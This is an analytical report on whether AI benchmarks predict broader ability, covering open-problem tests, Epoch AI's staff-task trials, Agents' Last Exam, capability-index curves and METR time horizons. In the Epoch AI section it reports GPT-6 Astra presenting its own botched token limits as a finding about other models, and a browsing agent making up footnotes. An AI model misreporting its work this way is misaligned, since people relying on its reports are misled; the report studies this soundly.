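ProofCouncil is a harness that calls models repeatedly to work through a problem and check the results. It solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra alone, at an extra cost of about $926 for each additional problem. GPT-6 Astra's correct proofs cost about $5 each. Some of First Proof's organisers and reviewers worry that access to computing power could become a barrier to basic research in mathematics.

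Both ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model solved two more problems than in June. With only ten problems, a rise from seven to nine could easily be chance, and October's problems may have been easier. Giving June's models the October problems would help show whether the rise came from better models or easier problems.

The referees also found faults that an automatic checker would miss. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average marks for exposition. These faults matter in research because other mathematicians need to understand a proof and know which parts are new.

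Refereeing is slow, and experts have to repeat it for every new system. Williams called grading AI proofs "kind of a painful, thankless task". The organisers can therefore manage only about ten problems at a time, which keeps the results imprecise. Requiring short proofs also limits how hard the problems can be. By October, each of the ten problems had been solved by at least one system, so the test, which began in February, was already close to its ceiling.

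First Proof uses new problems in every batch, and the next batch is due in January 2027. DARPA, the US defence research agency, helped pay for the October batch, along with the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI for Math Fund and Google.org. Anthropic and OpenAI gave unrestricted donations, which went only to scientific and outreach work. Both companies had an entry in the test, but the referees didn't know which system had written which proof. First Proof published the solutions, referee reports and logs.

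### How a list of open problems wears out

A test of unsolved problems can move toward saturation even though nobody can answer its questions at the start. By October 29, 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release. That release contained 372 groups of results from about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

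A quarter of the problems on the list were solved in two months. If a quarter of the remaining problems were solved every two months, half the list would be solved in about five months. That rate may not last, because most of the solutions may have come in a single burst and the easier problems were probably solved first.

The figure of 17 out of 68 includes solutions from anyone, by any method and at any cost, so it isn't a score for any model. OpenAI's own success rate was about 9%, or 6% if only full solutions count. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing, a range that includes Epoch AI's $300 limit.

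Once someone publishes a solution, later models may learn it in training. None of the models that Epoch AI had tested by the end of October had training data recent enough for this to matter. For newer models, Epoch AI plans to drop the problems solved before their training ended and compare all models on the rest. That removes the contamination but creates the same kind of bias as the screening for Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-6 Astra's five solved conjectures would all drop out, leaving it with a score of zero. A new model that solved two of the remaining problems would look like a large advance, even if it was no better than GPT-6 Astra had been on the full list.

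Results on the remaining problems also become harder to interpret. Suppose ten of the 50 tasks in FrontierMath: Open Problems are unsolvable. They are a fifth of the list at first, but half of what is left after AI has solved 30 of the others. A model that fails every remaining task may then be failing many that nobody could do. Nobody knows how hard the solvable ones are, either. The Erdős–Sós conjecture went unproved for 64 years, yet it had a short proof.

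Some problems listed as unsolved may already have been solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, but the model had found existing solutions in the literature. Those solutions were missing from Bloom's website only because Bloom hadn't known about them.

Open problems can run out, and before that they may be of little use for comparing two models. Four of the five models that Epoch AI tested scored zero, although they surely differ in ability. But a solution to an open problem matters even without a comparison. GPT-6 Astra's 3% on FrontierMath Erdős consisted of two new theorems. Neither depended on a secret answer key, and mathematicians can build on them.

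Epoch AI doesn't report percentages for FrontierMath: Open Problems, partly because it removes each problem once someone solves it. It suggests looking at how important the problems solved by AI are. Contributors rate each problem's importance in advance, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough". In January 2026, Epoch AI listed the reasons it might later discount a solution, such as an overlooked earlier result or the use of sheer computing power, to avoid being accused of changing its standards after the fact.

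The first problem AI solved was a conjecture from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reported that Brian had rated it moderately interesting and expected a solution to be publishable in a specialist journal. In July 2026 Epoch AI removed the problem because it judged in hindsight that the problem wasn't notable enough. The lowest category now requires a problem to be at least ten years old. This rule is reasonable for choosing new problems, but applying it to one that AI has already solved makes AI's record look weaker than it was under the original rating.

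## What high-scoring models could do outside the exams

FrontierMath is the easiest exam for checking whether high scores go with wider ability, because AI systems have also been working on mathematical problems that nobody had solved.

### Famous problems

In the first week of November 2026, a research system built on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum speed-ups. It had the proof by its third day, according to Linford (2026) in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*.

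OpenAI's AI produced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies physicists' account of the forces inside atomic nuclei. Linford's *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (2026) reported on November 12 that physicists appointed by OpenAI had examined the Lean version and affirmed it. The written proof is 1,147 pages long, and OpenAI had not yet released it. The million-dollar prize problem on Yang–Mills theory also asks for a proof of a "mass gap", a minimum mass for the theory's particles, and that half was still open in late November.

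The same month, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. The hypothesis implies that the number of primes up to x stays within roughly √x × log x of a standard estimate. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites a Lean version of the proof by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic that covers the generalised hypothesis, which extends the original to a whole family of functions.

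AI's progress on open mathematics problems followed the rise in FrontierMath scores fairly closely. The best score on Tier 4 went from 31% in January 2026 to 88% in June and 97.6% in September. Over the same months, AI settled Erdős's unit distance problem in May, ten more open problems in August and Navier–Stokes in September. People who predicted from the rising scores that AI would soon do new mathematics were right.

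They didn't get much notice, though. When the unit distance problem was resolved in May, GPT-5.5's published score on Tier 4 was 35%, not the 73% it later got on the corrected problems. Had the answer key been correct, a warning set to trigger at 50% would probably have come in April, when GPT-5.5 was released. Instead, it came in June, a month after the problem was resolved. Outsiders also had to wait for the scores of unreleased models. OpenAI announced the August results before it published GPT-6 Astra's exam scores.

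A near-perfect exam score doesn't mean that a model can solve most open problems. GPT-6 Astra solved only two of Epoch AI's 68 Erdős conjectures in its scored run. The famous proofs also took far more computing than an exam allows. If all of the roughly 10,000 agents that worked on Navier–Stokes ran for the full 88 hours, their combined running time was about 880,000 hours, or roughly a century. FrontierMath tested only one component of the systems that solved these problems, and others, such as the software that coordinates the agents, may have mattered as much.

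### Work at Epoch AI

A mathematics exam is most likely to be informative about mathematics. Epoch AI has also given models its own staff's work, with much less impressive results. Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 17, 2026) that none of six recent models had met the standard for employees on any task.

The study's design is clearest in an earlier round, from October, which *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) summarises. That round had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. According to Epoch AI, each of six models received about the same context as a new employee, plus its own workspace and Google account. The models had one attempt at each task and no human help.

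Each task has a rubric listing what Epoch AI would expect from an employee's work. People mark the output by hand, and the score is the share of rubric items the output meets. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely leave the task to AI. With any lower score, a person has to find and fix the faults, so a model can average 65% and still fail every task.

Some of the faults were serious. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Claude Fable 5.1, which had seen many examples of Epoch AI's graphics, put too much information into a chart that a human designer had kept simple.

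In November the models still reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, had trouble picking out the main findings and preferred their own output to better human work. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data center, but that standard is lower than the one for employees.

The November result is most interesting when set beside the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale:

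| Model | Round | Index | Average share of rubric met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 169 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 174 | 82% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | about 174 | 65% |

The two newest models are roughly tied on the index but 17 points apart on Epoch AI's tasks. If the two rounds are comparable, OpenAI's newer model scored about five points higher than its predecessor on the index but no higher on the tasks, while Anthropic's newer model improved on both.

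One reason may be that a single index hides differences between fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 has 167. GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead overall at the time. A model can therefore score well on the index because it is good at mathematics, which helps little with designing a chart.

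Chance is another possible reason, because there are so few tasks. Suppose the gap between the two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points. With 11 tasks, the standard error of the average gap is

30 / √11 ≈ 9 points

and the 95% margin is about 20 points, more than the gap itself. If the standard deviation is only 20 points, the margin is about 13, and the gap is probably real. Several attempts at each task would help to settle this.

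Another study from the same month put the two models in the opposite order. GDPx, a test by the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, although it did badly at software engineering. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reported that the best model at the test's launch three weeks earlier had scored only 12%. The 17-point gap is therefore evidence of how the models compare on Epoch AI's kind of work, but it doesn't show which is better at work in general.

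The finding that no model met the standard on any task also needs careful interpretation, because Epoch AI drops tasks that AI can already do. It removed a basic chart-making task after Claude Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on most first tries, and it now partly automates that work. If Epoch AI keeps dropping such tasks, models could take over much of its work while still failing every task in the study.

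Epoch AI first tried such a test in February 2026, in *How close is AI to taking my job?* The researcher Anson Ho described three tasks, all of which the AI failed. Claude Code rebuilt the website for an economic model, but many of its predictions were far from the original's. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that still had so many small errors after about 40 comments that Ho would rather have started again. ChatGPT Atlas copied an article into a newsletter but made up the footnotes. Ho gave AI a 5% to 10% chance of doing each task by the end of 2026, and an even chance by a date between late 2027 and early 2029, depending on the task.

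Models that can't do a job alone may still help people do it faster. In a small pilot, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to speed up a script for training a model (*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, 2026). People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. In this case, the model that helped more also does better on exams.

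### Agents' Last Exam

A larger test of professional work, *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), came out in June 2026. It has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, from manufacturing to law. More than 250 experts helped build it, and the tasks come from projects that took professionals days or weeks. By Sun and colleagues' count, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) covers only 20 of those fields, and they see it as testing what a model knows rather than what it can do.

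The agent (a model with its harness) works on a virtual computer with the software that professionals use. It can click, type, write code and edit files for up to five hours. A script then usually compares the agent's files with an expert's, which the agent can't see. Many tasks have a basic condition that the work must meet to score any points. For example, a program for a cutting machine scores zero if it would make the tool collide with something, however good the rest of the program is.

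Sun and colleagues made 150 tasks public and plan to rotate private ones in over time. They sort the public tasks into three tiers, which overlap slightly:

| Harness and model | Near-Term (67 tasks), solved | Near-Term, average partial credit | Full-Spectrum (55 tasks), solved | Last-Exam (38 tasks), solved | All tasks, solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 38.1% | 64.7% | 22.7% | 0% | 24.0% |
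| ALE-Claw, GPT-5.5 | 32.8% | 67.4% | 23.6% | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5 | 34.3% | 63.4% | 20.9% | 0% | 22.0% |
| Grok CLI, Grok 4.3 | 9.0% | 30.4% | 7.3% | 0% | 6.6% |

In the same month, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on FrontierMath's Tier 4. A high score on research-level mathematics evidently didn't mean that a model could finish ordinary professional work.

The partial credit shows the same pattern as Epoch AI's rubric. On the easiest tier, the best agents got about two-thirds of the marks but fully solved just over a third of the tasks. Sun and colleagues also classified the failures of one agent, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. In about three-quarters of these failures, the agent had misunderstood the task or chosen a poor approach, which the researchers attribute mainly to a lack of specialist knowledge. Agents also tended to write improvised scripts instead of using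 the specialist software.

The top three differ by two percentage points, or about three tasks, which is too small a gap to rank them. The 2.6% on the hardest tier is a single task out of 38, and an agent that fails all 38 could still have a true success rate of up to about 8%. The tier is also hard partly because of how its tasks were chosen, since Sun and colleagues describe it as the tasks on which most agents score 0%. The 24% success rate on all the public tasks is a better guide to what agents could do.

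These results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and scores on related tests have been rising. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6%, against 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about half as long per task. The Center for AI Safety, one of HLE's makers, tests agents on freelance projects such as architectural drawings and animations. Human judges decide whether the work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the test came out and 15.8% in July 2026.

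Agents' Last Exam and Epoch AI's study have opposite weaknesses. A script can mark thousands of attempts, but only if there is a definite result to check. Sun and colleagues would reject "design a role-playing game with monsters" as a task, but accept "reproduce this existing game". Ho argues that such requirements limit benchmarks to clean, closed-ended tasks and leave out the messy parts of real jobs. For instance, GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on OpenAI's GDPval by early 2026, yet Ho saw little effect on the economy. Epoch AI's tasks include more of these messy parts, but people have to mark every answer, so there are only a few tasks, all from one employer.

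### Easy questions, many times over

High-scoring models also make mistakes on tasks that most people find easy. Kelly and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind built Humanity's First Exam to measure how often. One prompt shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The 544 prompts form 136 families of four closely related prompts. The strictest measure gives a model credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly in all four tries, which takes 16 correct answers in a row.

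Suppose two models each take ten families, giving 160 answers, and each makes five mistakes. Both are right 97% of the time. If one model makes all five mistakes in the same family, it gets credit for nine families, or 90%. If the other makes one mistake in each of five families, it gets credit for only five, or 50%. Their ordinary scores are the same, but someone who wants to know which jobs are safe to hand over would much prefer the first model.

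The top five of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. When they had to be right every time on a whole family, their average fell to 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. They therefore fell short on about 19 of the 136 families. If a model has an independent 97% chance of being right on each try, it should succeed on only

0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61%

of families. The real figure is much higher, so the mistakes must be concentrated in certain families. The models are dependable on most of these easy tasks and undependable on a few. Pictures cause most of the trouble: 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and longer reasoning helped much less there than with text and symbols.

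However, Kelly and colleagues screened the questions with models, as HLE's makers did. A prompt could start a family of questions only if at least one of five older models failed it at least once in four tries, so questions that models get wrong are more common in the exam than in ordinary use. People might not get every family right 16 times in a row either, because Kelly and colleagues aimed only to choose tasks that a majority of people can do.

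The result still matters for work that consists of many easy steps, such as Ho's newsletter task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never notices its mistakes, will complete 50 steps without an error only about 60% of the time.

### What a handful of models can show

Measuring how well an exam predicts performance elsewhere requires comparing many models on both. With only six models, even a correlation of 0.81 between exam scores and work scores is barely significant, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.98. Newer models also tend to be better at almost everything, so comparing old models with new ones would make even unrelated skills look correlated. Comparing models of the same age avoids this, but their exam scores are often too close together to show whether higher scores go with better work.

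A small study can show that high exam scores don't guarantee good work elsewhere, because one clear case is enough, and Claude Fable 5's results in June provide one. Showing that exam scores are useless for predicting such work would take much more. The evidence suggests they have some predictive value, since scores on tests of such work have generally risen with exam scores, though from a much lower starting point.

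### Does AGI have to be even?

People who accept all these results still disagree about whether the models are AGI. In September 2026 Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, summarized OpenAI president Greg Brockman's view of GPT-6 Astra as "Greg says AGI is here". Two months later Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Mollick had asked it to start a profitable business and do original academic research, among other things. On this view, a system that can do difficult work in so many fields is general even if it has odd weaknesses, since people have uneven abilities too.

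MindStudio reports that the ARC Prize team cautioned against treating a near-perfect score on its own test as proof of general intelligence. A commenter on Hong and colleagues' article, writing as Foundation's Edge, argues that a model's weakest abilities determine what it can be trusted with. The commenter cites a scoring method that penalises uneven ability and lowers GPT-5's result on a set of cognitive tests from 57% to about 24%.

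The method of combining scores can affect the result more than the choice of model. A system that scores 90% on nine abilities and 10% on the tenth has an ordinary average of 82%. Its geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is 72%. If only the weakest ability counts, it scores 10%.

If AGI has to cover the full range of human intellectual work, the stricter view seems right for now. At Epoch AI in November 2026, every report from even the best model needed correcting, and an employer couldn't replace a member of staff with such a model. But a model can change a field without being AGI in this sense. Mathematicians were already dealing with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis when models still made simple errors, such as miscounting coffee mugs.

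## Whether a fixed test can stay a canary

The best scores on a new exam often stay low for a while, then climb quickly and level off near the top in an S-shaped curve. The curve gives a rough idea of how long a test will be useful and what its makers can do to make it last longer.

### One scale for models and tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses such a curve to place models and tests on one scale. Epoch AI compares this to chess, where puzzles can have ratings just as players do. Each model has a capability C, and each test has a difficulty D and a steepness k:

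expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(C − D)))

A model should score 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its capability.

Epoch AI can't observe C, D or k directly, so it looks for the values that best fit the scores it has collected on 41 tests. Models with scores on several tests link those tests to one another. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 92% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 1% on a practice version of the AIME. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 91% on the practice AIME and 27% on FrontierMath. The practice AIME therefore connects GSM8K, which is useful for comparing GPT-4 with weaker models, to FrontierMath, which is useful for comparing GPT-5 with stronger ones.

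The scale has arbitrary units and no maximum. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which Google DeepMind funded. On tests with more than 40 scores, the paper's fitted curves explained about 81% of the variation on average.

### How long a climb takes

Solving the formula for C gives the capability a model needs to reach a score s:

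C = D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / k

For 90%, the logarithm is ln 9, or about 2.2, and for 10% it is −2.2. Going from 10% to 90% therefore takes a capability gain of

2 × ln 9 / k ≈ 4.39 / k

With k = 0.2, that is 22 points. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. At that rate, gaining 22 points takes about 19 months.

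Models take 19 months to climb from 10% to 90% regardless of the test's difficulty, D. If the makers raise D by seven points, models reach every score six months later. A harder test mainly lengthens the initial period when every model scores near zero and the scores can't be used to compare them.

Steepness makes a much bigger difference. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives fitted values for two tests of the same difficulty, 145.4. They are ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The last column uses six points a year, Epoch AI's estimate for models without reasoning.

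| Test | k | Points from 10% to 90% | Time at 14 points a year | Time at 6 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 0.08 | 55 | 47 months | 110 months |
| Illustration | 0.20 | 22 | 19 months | 44 months |
| ARC-AGI | 0.21 | 21 | 18 months | 42 months |

Faster progress shortens the time that any test stays useful, however hard its questions are. This may be one reason recent exams stopped being useful sooner than MMLU did.

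A test's curve is shallower if its questions vary more in difficulty. Suppose half the questions have a difficulty of 150 and half 170, each with k = 0.2. The average score then rises from 10% to 90% over 34 points, which takes 29 months instead of 19.

The extra ten months cost precision. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on LessWrong, imagines a test with 1,000 questions. If they are all about equally hard, the test is very sensitive to small differences between models, but only over a narrow range. If they vary widely, the test covers a longer range with fewer questions at each level. When a typical error in the score is e, the resulting error in the capability estimate is roughly

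e / (k × s × (1 − s))

According to *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50% on FrontierMath's Tier 4 measures a model's capability to within 0.75 points, but a score of 95% only to within four. At 14 points a year, those margins equal about three weeks and more than three months of progress. By the paper's formula, a test with a shallow curve (k = 0.08) is also two and a half times less precise at 50% than one with a steeper curve (k = 0.2) and the same noise.

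### Where the curve fails

The two examples for Tier 4 imply a difficulty of 161.6 and a steepness of about 0.2, so it is possible to check the curve against real scores:

| Model | Index | Score from the curve | Actual Tier 4 score | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 9% | 13% | v1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 21% | 31% | v1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 35% | 38% | v1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 47% | 83% | v2 |
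| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 50% | 73% | v2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 82% | 98% | v2 |

The curve is somewhat too low for the first three models and far too low for the others. To match the last three scores, Tier 4's difficulty would have to be about five to twelve points lower, equivalent to four to ten months of progress. The corrected answer key may explain much of this gap if the curve relies on scores from before June 2026. The formula assumes that a good enough model can reach 100%, so it treats questions with wrong answers in the key as extremely hard.

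Ho and colleagues point out another reason to expect such errors. Few models have done well on the newest tests, so most of the scores come from the flat bottom of the curve, and the fit tends to overestimate the difficulty. Forecasts of how long a new exam will last that are based on the curve are therefore likely to be too long.

Real scores can also climb more steeply than in the illustration. On ARC-AGI-3's standard harness, the best score rose from under 1% to 79% in eight months, while the highest index rose from about 159 to 174. That implies a k of at least 0.38. If the index rose 14 points a year, the best score on a test that steep would go from 10% to 90% in ten months or less.

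The rate of progress can also change. Using data from September 1, 2026, Epoch AI projected that the next record-setting model in mid-November would have an index of about 168, with a 90% range from 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 came out that month with 174, at the top of the range.

A single index also hides uneven abilities in models other than GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Anthropic's models have long done better on software tests and worse on mathematics than their overall index would predict, though the gap in mathematics may be closing.

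### The case against fixed tests

The argument that a fixed test can't stay a canary has four premises:

1. A fixed test has a finite number of questions.
2. AI capability keeps rising.
3. Developers aim at prominent tests.
4. A test that models have passed gives no further warning.

If all four are true, every fixed test eventually stops giving warnings, and a famous one probably stops sooner.

A fixed test has a finite number of questions and therefore a maximum score, but models may take a long time to reach it. At the current rate of progress, they would take almost four years to go from 10% to 90% on a test whose scores rise as steeply with ability as WeirdML's. Test makers can also include problems that nobody has solved, but covering a wider range of ability with the same number of questions makes a test less precise.

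Capability keeps rising, but this trend could change. Ho and colleagues mention that slower growth in computing power could slow it down, and that AI's own contribution to research could speed it up. If progress stopped, a fixed test would last indefinitely, but there would also be much less to warn about. If the pace doubled to 28 points a year, the 19-month climb would take less than ten months, so a fixed test wears out fastest when people most need a warning.

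**Developers aim at prominent tests and advertise their results.** When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it listed three tests the model had saturated: FrontierMath's Tier 4, ARC-AGI-3 and the hacking test ExploitBench. Epoch AI acknowledges that its index overestimates some models because their developers optimise for certain tests, and it sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more.

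But training a model to solve hard mathematics problems may also make it good at mathematics, and the proofs of 2026 suggest that this happened. The score becomes misleading when it rises faster than the ability it is meant to measure. Suppose a model's results on other tests suggest it should score 50% on a test with k = 0.2, but it scores 80%. The difference equals ln 4 / 0.2, or about seven points, which is six months of progress, so a warning set at 80% would come six months early. One early warning may do little harm, but people may start to ignore warnings if this keeps happening. Comparing the score with results on less famous tests, or on held-out questions, can reveal the problem.

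**A passed test gives no further warning.** A tripwire has to work only once, so its validity (whether a model that crosses the line has the ability the line stands for) matters more than how long it lasts. A test that is soon passed may even make a better tripwire, because the date of crossing is clearer. If scores rise as steeply as on ARC-AGI, a model's expected score goes from 40% to 60% in about three months of progress. If they rise as they do on WeirdML, the same gain takes nearly nine months.

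This is the best defence of fixed tests, but it is hard to show that a test is valid. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) argues that an overall score depends on the test as well as the system, and doesn't really show what the system can or cannot do. Miners could learn from experience how canaries reacted to bad air, but nobody can yet compare exam scores from before and after AGI arrives, so any threshold score for AGI depends on an argument about what AGI requires.

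Test makers can at least check whether scores predict something else. Ho and colleagues used scores to predict the length of software tasks that models could complete, a measure developed by METR. Among the 18 tests with enough data, the typical test explained 62% of the variation, while the combined index explained 85%. SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench predicted task length less accurately than always guessing the average. LiveBench regularly gets new questions, so adding fresh questions evidently doesn't guarantee that a test is valid.

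A tripwire must also give enough notice. Suppose a dangerous ability appears at an index of 180 and the test has a difficulty of 170. If the warning is triggered when a model scores 50%, it comes about nine months ahead at the current rate of progress, and about four at twice that rate. If the makers have overestimated the gap between the warning and the ability by ten points, the warning comes too late to give any notice.

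The four premises therefore rule out a single fixed test as a lasting canary, but not a series of fixed tests, each with a threshold that models cross once. Someone would have to keep adding harder tests and justify each threshold separately.

### What the remedies give up

Test makers have tried several ways around the problem:

| Remedy | What it offers | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing questions | room for scores to rise | a score with the same meaning every year |
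| Joining many tests on one scale | comparisons over many years | a concrete meaning |
| Measuring task length | a unit that people understand | breadth, and precision on long tasks |
| Registering thresholds in advance | a claim that is hard to reinterpret later | information about models far from the threshold |

HLE-Rolling and First Proof both replace questions. If the makers of such a test raise its difficulty by 14 points a year and capability rises by the same amount, a best score of 50% stays at 50%. The progress then shows up only in D, which a list of scores leaves out. The makers can measure the change in D by giving the old and new versions to the same model. If its score falls from 50% to 30%, and k is 0.2, the new version is about four points harder. They should use a model that they didn't use to choose the new questions, because otherwise the selection effect will exaggerate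 the difference.

The Epoch Capabilities Index does this kind of linking across many tests, but it still needs new ones. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, after adjustment for effects such as guessing. If frontier models saturated all the current tests, the next model would have no score on the index until someone wrote new tests.

The index also depends on which tests it includes. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* lets people recalculate it with a different selection. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one test into two similar halves would double its weight, even though the questions and answers would stay the same. They defend using a single number because it is simple and predicts most scores well. The index's units are meaningful only for comparing models, so no particular value stands for AGI.

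An index can still signal a change in the rate of progress. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling of that rate, and with a moderate amount of noise their method detected it within two to three months. But in simulations without an acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time. If one period in five contains a real acceleration, and the method detects every one, only about 40% of its alarms will be real. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate.

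### Measuring tasks by human time

METR's measure is easier to understand. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a human expert. If p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, METR fits the curve

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

and finds the time at which p is 50%:

time horizon = 2^(α/β)

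This is the same S-shaped curve as before, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the model can work on its own, and that models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. It also doesn't mean that a model will succeed half the time on every task of that length. GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always completed about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic marking.

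In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra of METR calls this the most useful framework for making benchmark results intuitive. Steinhardt compares METR's chart of time horizons to the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide that helped make climate change a global concern. The chart agrees fairly well with Epoch AI's index. When the index came out, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. A gain of fourteen points a year would then mean a doubling every 4.3 months, close to METR's estimate of four.

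The strongest criticism is that each doubling of the time horizon may not always represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, comparing how hard each task was for the models with how long it took people. Among tasks that took people two to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend itself.

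The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or about five months of progress at METR's rate. So the measure is better for following a trend than for deciding when a model has crossed a threshold such as 40 hours.

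Although a scale based on time has no upper limit, METR can measure only as far as its tasks allow. In January, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the larger set as nearly saturated, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

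Timing people on longer tasks takes a lot of work. METR usually has about four people attempt each task. At that rate, 30 tasks of 160 hours each would take 19,200 hours, or almost ten years of full-time work for one person. If models' time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will grow from 16 hours to 160 in just over a year.

In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new set of tasks includes much longer ones and some that require judgment. One task was to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring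 philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tasks but said much more work was needed.

A task that every model fails can't measure progress, but it could be a good way to detect a new ability. The first AI-designed test that METR's researchers want to use would be direct evidence that AI can do part of their job. This evidence would depend on their opinion, so they would need to agree in advance on what counts as useful and judge the designs without knowing who or what produced them.

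### Thresholds registered in advance

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's safety commitments, includes a threshold of this kind. AI progress counts as dramatically accelerated if it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, and if automation of that research is a plausible cause. The threshold is based on the pace of AI progress, so it can't become saturated the way an exam can.

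Within months, Anthropic said in a November 2026 securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Days later METR published an assessment of the company, based on access to internal information. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its main finding as progress at about twice the earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to three times. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra hadn't worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version.

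The threshold was clear, but the best estimate is right on it, and the range includes values well below it. In Cotra's summary of the policy, Anthropic's "observe or expect" standard doesn't specify how sure the company has to be. A stricter rule could name a probability, such as acting once there is an even chance that progress has doubled. An estimate of two with this range would probably be enough under that rule, but it wouldn't be under one that required 95% confidence.

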